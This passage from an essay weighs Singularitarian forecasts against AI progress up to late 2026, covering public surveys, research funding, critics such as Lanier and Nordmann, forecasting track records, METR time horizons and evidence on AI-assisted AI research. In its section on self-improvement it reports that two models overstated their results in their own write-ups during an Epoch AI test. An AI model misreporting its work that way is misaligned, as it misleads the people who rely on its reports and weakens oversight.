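Artists and prize-winners are unusual, so it would help to know what the public imagines. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, finds that people in Asia and Latin America are more likely on average to feel excited about products and services that use AI, while people in Europe and North America are more likely to feel nervous. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) draws on several large surveys and finds that people in Southeast Asia are consistently the most optimistic, and trust their own governments most to regulate AI.

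Britain is one of the gloomier countries. According to Ipsos' *The British reserve*, 62 per cent of Britons say products that use AI make them nervous, and 29 per cent say they feel excited. Across all 32 countries, the averages are 50 per cent nervous and 51 per cent excited. Ipsos reports that many people feel both, so the hope and fear that Cave and Dihal found side by side in stories also occur together in the same person.

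These differences are evidence against the idea that everybody now feels the same about AI, but they tell us little about the futures people imagine, because Ipsos asked about products and services, not about the world people would like to live in. A farmer in Indonesia who expects an app to diagnose diseases in his rice and an investor in Singapore who expects to live for ever could both tick "excited". Two Britons could be equally nervous, one about her job and the other about human extinction. People can also feel differently about the same future, so the variety of feelings in a survey like this doesn't measure the variety of imagined futures.

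The worldbuilding contest's organisers came closer to asking a useful question. A pollster could ask a thousand people in each country to describe an ordinary day in 2045, without telling them whether AGI exists, and repeat the survey every five years. People from different countries would have to sort the answers into types, and they would probably disagree about what the types should be.

### Imagined, funded and heard

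The claim that people imagine fewer futures has the least support. None of the studies compares the futures people imagined at two dates, and many alternatives have been published. Ziauddin Sardar was already complaining in 1993 that forecasters had pushed other cultures out of the future, so it would be hard to show that Singularitarians inherited a rich variety of futures and reduced it. Perhaps most people can picture only a few futures, but that may always have been true.

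There is better evidence that money has concentrated on a few aims. Corporate ties grew between the two dates compared, and few researchers outside large companies can afford the computing power for the most expensive work. This is not proof, because total research has also grown, and unusual projects may receive more money than before even as their share shrinks.

It is harder to judge whether the public hears of fewer futures. Citations, stock images and national AI plans suggest that a few visions get most of the attention. But the 302 responses Bakiner analysed show that European officials received a range of views. The studies of images and stories also don't establish that images or stories were more varied in the past.

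Commercial interest seems the most likely cause, at least of the concentration of money. In *Human agency and the technoscientific dilemma*, the futurist Slaughter (2024) recalls that governments once had their own institutions for thinking about the future, such as the Office of Technology Assessment in Washington and Australia's Commission for the Future. Politicians who wanted smaller government considered them unnecessary, and consultants took over the forms of forecasting that businesses found useful. Slaughter also blames Silicon Valley's marketing for encouraging Americans to confuse rapid technological change with "the future". He writes as an angry opponent of the industry and doesn't count how many futures disappeared with the institutions. But the dates support him, since Congress closed the Office of Technology Assessment in 1995, five years before Yudkowsky and his colleagues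 founded the Singularity Institute.

The values in Birhane's papers suggest a commercial cause too. Any company that sells software wants performance and efficiency, whether or not its managers know of I. J. Good's ideas. Investors didn't need a prophecy to crowd into expert systems in the 1980s, or to leave when the profits disappointed them.

Singularitarian ideas probably had more influence on the stated purpose of the money. Some early investors in AI companies held those ideas, and organisations close to the movement still choose the subjects of prize contests. Open Philanthropy's *AI Worldviews Contest* (2023) offered $225,000 for essays on when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be. The Future of Life Institute's *Superintelligence Imagined* (2024) offered $70,000 in main prizes for creative work on the risks of superintelligence and received more than 180 entries. Funders are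 entitled to choose their subjects, and both of these are worth studying, but neither contest offered a prize for original ideas about living without AGI. Both sums are also tiny by the industry's standards, since Microsoft's billion-dollar investment in OpenAI was more than 4,000 times the larger one.

The reported definition of AGI as $100 billion in profits combines the two causes, because it sets a financial test for a goal that Singularitarians made famous.

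The case against the news media is the weakest. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* gives examples of journalists who repeated claims about AGI uncritically, but examples can't show how much coverage other futures received or whether they once received more. Reporters depend on companies for announcements, so they probably amplify a choice that investors have already made. The pairing of paradise with ruin is also older than their coverage of AGI. In Čapek's *R.U.R.*, which opened in 1921, the manufacturers promise that robots will free everyone from work, and by the end the robots have killed all but one of the humans.

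## What recent AI progress settles and what it does not

Čapek's robots were fiction, and for most of the following century a critic could reasonably doubt that anyone would build a machine to do intellectual work. Many critics of the Singularitarians combined this doubt with their criticism of the worldview. But the doubt was a forecast, and by the end of 2026 there is enough evidence to judge it.

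### Software that breaks before it bends

In his 2000 manifesto, Lanier accepted that hardware would keep getting faster but thought software was getting worse. Indexing the files on his laptop had taken about an hour ten years earlier, and now took all night on a far better laptop. Doubling the size of a problem often more than doubles the work, disk capacity had grown faster than the speed of connections to disks, and programmers kept adding new code to old code that didn't quite fit it. Above all, he called software brittle because it "breaks before it bends", so one wrong character can stop an enormous program. If hardware improved for another twenty or thirty years, he expected "a planet of helpdesks", where maintaining computers would occupy almost everyone alive.

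He also thought that no clever program would escape, because in computers, as in nature, the parts that change quickly don't change very much. Germs soon adapt to a new drug but would take a very long time to become owls. So he didn't expect a neural network running on an old operating system to grow until it had an insight and rewrote that system.

In *One Half of an Argument*, Kurzweil (2001) invited Jaron Lanier to try using a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs were slow because people kept asking them to do more, and that some complex software, such as the kind that lands aircraft, hardly ever failed. In 1985, $5,000 bought a speech recognition program that knew 1,000 words after three hours of training. By 2001, $50 bought one that knew 100,000 words after five minutes. Kurzweil admitted that programmers' productivity was doubling only about every six years, much more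 slowly than hardware power. But he worked on pattern recognition, where programmers used neural nets and similar methods that adjust themselves to examples. Because nobody writes out such a system's behaviour line by line, he argued, it can become more complex without becoming more brittle.

Kurzweil won this argument. Today's large models are neural nets, and they have succeeded even at mathematical proof, where one wrong step invalidates the result. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (May 2026). In November an AI-assisted proof settled the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the spacing of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The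 computer scientist Scott Aaronson recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs the same month of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Both come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step. Statistical methods can meet a standard of perfection, partly because a checker can reject the failures.

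Software has changed as much. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public models had reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

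The trend is more reliable than the 27-hour estimate. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the estimates of how long people need for each task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Multiplying a task's length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that a task that takes a person thirty minutes is hardly more difficult for an AI than one that takes two minutes. Going from thirty minutes to five hours is much harder than going from three minutes to thirty, so the recent gains are more impressive than the early ones.

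Lanier's view gets some support from ordinary work, where tasks are messier and nobody has prepared an automatic check. AI is very useful there, but someone still has to check its work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared benchmark-based forecasts with figures from inside OpenAI and Google for how long a task AI can complete 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmarks gave 26.7 hours for the best models in September, 133 times OpenAI's own figure and 177 times Google's, which implies that the real limits were about 12 minutes and 9 minutes. Some of the tasks that employees set may have been impossible for anyone, which would make the models look worse than they are. But OpenAI also found that its agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided and failed at 75 per cent of one kind of complex coding task, according to *AI agents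 ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026).

Lanier's forecast still failed. He had called AI an "intellectual mistake" and said there was no evidence that people could write software that could design its own successors. He hedged by writing that faster hardware wouldn't overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements", and deep learning might count as one. But if it does, he predicted only that software would stay bad until someone found a way to improve it. He also correctly predicted that a program would pass Turing's test before long, though he didn't think this would show that the machine was intelligent.

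### A grandmother's century

In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) denied that technical progress was accelerating. His grandmother, born in the 1880s, saw the arrival of electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the atomic bomb before she died in the 1960s. Child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80 per cent in those years. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought that only computers and the birth-control pill had changed his own life as deeply. He attributed the steep rise in productivity since 1750 to capitalism, which he distinguished from technical progress.

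One reader of the article had the same impression until he tried to list what had changed since 1957. After listing pacemakers, satellites, cash machines and near-painless dentistry, he decided he had been wrong. Lists like this can't settle much, because nobody knows how to weigh one invention against another. Economic figures are a better guide and mostly support Nordmann. The economist Robert Gordon calculated in 2016 that the part of American growth usually credited to innovation averaged about 1.9 per cent a year from 1920 to 1970, and only about 0.6 per cent from 1970 to 1994.

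Nordmann's claim failed as a prediction about AI, where progress has been fast and has sped up. METR's time horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025 and now doubles more than three times a year. Nordmann could still reply that these advances have not yet helped children as much as antibiotics did.

Nordmann was also right to doubt a forecast about brain-computer communication. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute directly from the brain, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts concluded that this kind of communication would be as fast as speech by 2020. At that rate of growth it would have been hundreds of times faster, with about 1.4 million bits a minute against roughly 6,000 for a person saying 150 five-letter words. Nordmann objected that each bit took great concentration, and that nobody knew enough about how thoughts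 correspond to events in the brain. In 2023 Stanford researchers reported that a woman who had lost intelligible speech could produce 62 words a minute through an implant. That was a wonderful result for her, but it was less than half the speed of conversation and came three years after the predicted date.

The reader who made the list also noticed that Nordmann's objection does not weaken I. J. Good's version of the singularity, since a self-improving machine could arrive even after a century of stagnation.

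In 2013 Dale Carrico remarked that AI's champions had only ever failed. This was a fair comment on their grandest promises, such as the AI pioneer Herbert Simon's 1965 prediction that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. But Carrico's remark was already false of the field as a whole. A machine had beaten the world chess champion in 1997, and in 2012 a neural net had won the main image-recognition contest with an error rate of about 15 per cent, against 26 per cent for the runner-up.

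Past failure is also weak evidence about the future. Suppose someone in 2013 knew only that researchers had failed in each of the 57 years since the Dartmouth workshop in 1956. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every possible success rate as equally likely, gives a 58/71 chance that they would also fail in each of the next thirteen years. That leaves an 18 per cent chance of success by 2026.

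### The believers' dates

The Singularitarians' own forecasts deserve the same treatment, and the dated ones are the easiest to check.

| Forecast | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Good, 1965: an ultraintelligent machine, more likely than not, in the twentieth century | Failed |
| Vinge, 1993: superhuman intelligence no earlier than 2005 and no later than 2030 | Right about 2005; 2030 still open |
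| Kurzweil, 2001: detailed models of all the brain's regions within thirty years | Open, but a long way off |
| Kurzweil, 2002: a machine passes Turing's test by 2029 | Achieved early in a short version |
| Kurzweil, 2005: a singularity in 2045 | Open |

Kurzweil's forecast about the Turing test looks the best. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people hold five-minute conversations with a person and a program at once. When the program was GPT-4.5 playing an assigned character, people took it for the human 73 per cent of the time. Kurzweil's $20,000 bet about the test with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor has stricter terms, including two-hour interviews.

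Kurzweil's forecast about the brain matters because, as he told Lanier, he expected engineers to learn how to write intelligent software by taking the human brain apart. In 2024 researchers finished mapping the connections in the brain of an adult fruit fly, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a map of connections is not a working model. AI companies got their results by training neural nets on enormous amounts of text, without first reverse-engineering the brain. Kurzweil had allowed that there might be other routes, but his forecast of the date was more accurate than his forecast of the method.

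Ray Kurzweil's record over many small predictions depends on who judges it. In 2010 he reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and judged 86 per cent of them entirely or essentially correct. A decade later, volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong assessed his predictions for 2019 and found more than half of them false. The predictions were different, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the first is less trustworthy because he graded himself.

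People with no stake in the singularity did badly in the other direction. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 80 specialists in AI and other risks and 89 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The superforecasters gave a 2.3 per cent chance that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6 per cent. Two AI systems did it in July 2025. The institute also asked how well AI would be doing by mid-2025 on three standard tests:

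| Test | Chance superforecasters gave the actual result | Chance specialists gave it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Reading long texts (QuALITY) | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Events with a 9 per cent chance do happen, and a surprise on one test makes surprises on the others more likely, but both groups were too cautious every time. The superforecasters, who had less reason to be excited about AI, missed by more. Eliezer Yudkowsky did better on the Olympiad. In a bet recorded in 2022 with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, he gave a gold medal by 2025 at least a 16 per cent chance, while Christiano gave it less than 8. Yudkowsky could have given that figure and still expected it not to happen.

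Forecasters can overcorrect as well. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave 24 hours as her middle estimate for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. By March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. METR's figure in November was 27 hours. The tasks had changed by then, so the comparison is rough, but her January estimate seems to have been good.

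### Is AI improving itself?

A machine can prove theorems and write code without setting off the runaway process that Good described. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in June 2026 that nobody had achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which an AI designs its own successor without human help. How close anyone has come is still an open question.

The best evidence of a speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), summarises its findings. AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and help from AI itself probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising further.

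OpenAI has published a measure of how badly each of 13 models predicts text from the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this error fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since then, roughly seven times as fast. These figures don't show how much of the acceleration came from AI's help and how much from human ideas or extra computing power.

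Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant speed-up in Google DeepMind's progress, although AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google attributed the new model's unusually high score to more computing power and organisational investment. But in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026).

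Kavukcuoglu may have been using the phrase loosely, to mean any help that AI gives with building AI. Things may also have changed in a few weeks, given the current pace of progress. But Google's report relied on an index that Google had tracked over time, and the head of a company has reasons to sound excited in an interview. The report therefore deserves more weight than the interview until somebody publishes a newer measurement.

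In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested invention directly by asking models to devise a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better but didn't fully solve the task, and they already knew of the method, so their results are weaker evidence about invention.

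METR's staff got a similar result when they asked models to design new tests of AI. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff judged none of the designs useful, although METR rates the newest models' performance on such tasks as "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

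None of these results gives a value for *k*, the average number of further improvements that each improvement triggers. AI could double the speed of research and then bring smaller and smaller gains until the pace levels off, or it could keep doubling it. The two cases look the same after the first doubling, and the industry has perhaps one reliable measurement so far.

Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence behind that measurement, because Anthropic redacted the majority of what METR found most informative. Anthropic understandably wanted to avoid helping its competitors, and METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. But Nordmann had warned that people working on very complex technology must trust one another's claims and have little incentive to challenge them, and his worry fits this case better than it fitted the brain implants.

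Fisher and Severini argued in January 2025 that disagreements about transformative AI are mostly disagreements about how history works. They placed a heavy burden of proof on anyone who thinks the transformation is inevitable. Believers have since used measurements to meet much of that burden for claims about what machines can do. They haven't met it for claims about an intelligence explosion, and the evidence still doesn't show that the transformation is inevitable.

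### Right about the machine

In 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed talk of getting power from atoms as "moonshine". Within days Leo Szilard, a younger physicist, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Szilard was right about what was possible, and Rutherford was wrong. In July 1945 Szilard and 69 colleagues petitioned the American president not to use the bomb on Japan unless it had first refused publicly announced terms of surrender. Who had been right in 1933 about what was possible could not settle whether the bomb should be used.

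The Singularitarians deserve credit for taking powerful AI seriously when most academics didn't, and their next forecast deserves a better hearing as a result. Their success also makes questions about goals more urgent. But a good forecast of how well machines will write code doesn't support the view that the future should contain as much intelligence as possible, or any particular way of weighing the value of a river against that of a power station.

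Being right doesn't settle who should choose the goals either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) says that the company has reached its goal of building an automated "research intern" and is making strong progress towards an automated researcher by March 2028. Its staff still decide what to work on. OpenAI also says that AGI "must be democratically governed", and that whether to go ahead with rapid self-improvement must depend partly on informed democratic choices. This is very close to what the critics have been asking for, but so far the company has set the dates itself and announced them to the public.

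A society can also decline a technology that works. Austria built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, but in a 1978 referendum 50.5 per cent of voters rejected putting it into operation, even though reactors were known to work. A Singularitarian will answer that AI is different because a neighbour's AI could design better AI, which a country would have to worry about even if it built none itself. That is a fair reply, but it relies on an intelligence explosion, the part of the forecast that remains unsettled.

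### The shrinking remainder

Recent AI progress has most weakened the critics who defended human importance by naming something machines could never do. Leif Weatherby, a literary scholar at New York University, criticizes this habit as "remainder humanism" in *Language Machines* (2025), though he isn't defending the AI industry. The remainder is whatever machines can't yet do, and people who define humanity by it have to change their definition each time engineers succeed. Weatherby thinks large language models show that a machine without a mind can produce language from the patterns in a culture's writing. Literary scholars have long studied how language works apart from any speaker's intentions, so he thinks they should explain these systems instead of insisting that the output isn't really language.

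Kurzweil complained in 2001 that until computers match people in every respect, sceptics can dismiss each achievement by pointing to goals that AI hasn't reached. He was right, but believers can also defend their forecast indefinitely by postponing the date.

We can test whether an argument depends on what machines still can't do by supposing that they can do it and seeing whether the argument holds. If villagers oppose a reservoir because no engineer can predict where the water will go, a better model answers that objection, but not the objection that nobody asked them whether they wanted to sell their village. Carrico's point that progress is always progress towards somebody's ends survives this test, although his remark about AI's failures does not. Lanier's observation that people borrow money they don't need so that a credit-rating program will score them higher also survives, because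 a cleverer program might make them do it more.

Readers would take Weatherby's criticism too far if they concluded that limits don't matter. A hospital that wants to use an AI needs to know that it is wrong one time in five on short tasks. Although that error rate is a poor basis for a theory of what nurses are, it is a good reason to have a nurse check the AI's work this year.

No test of ability shows whether a machine is conscious, so the proofs of 2026 don't refute the belief that only living things feel anything. But nobody can use that belief to predict what machines will fail at. Lanier can keep computers outside his circle of empathy whatever they prove about prime numbers, as long as he doesn't use his reason for doing so to predict which theorem will be too hard for them.
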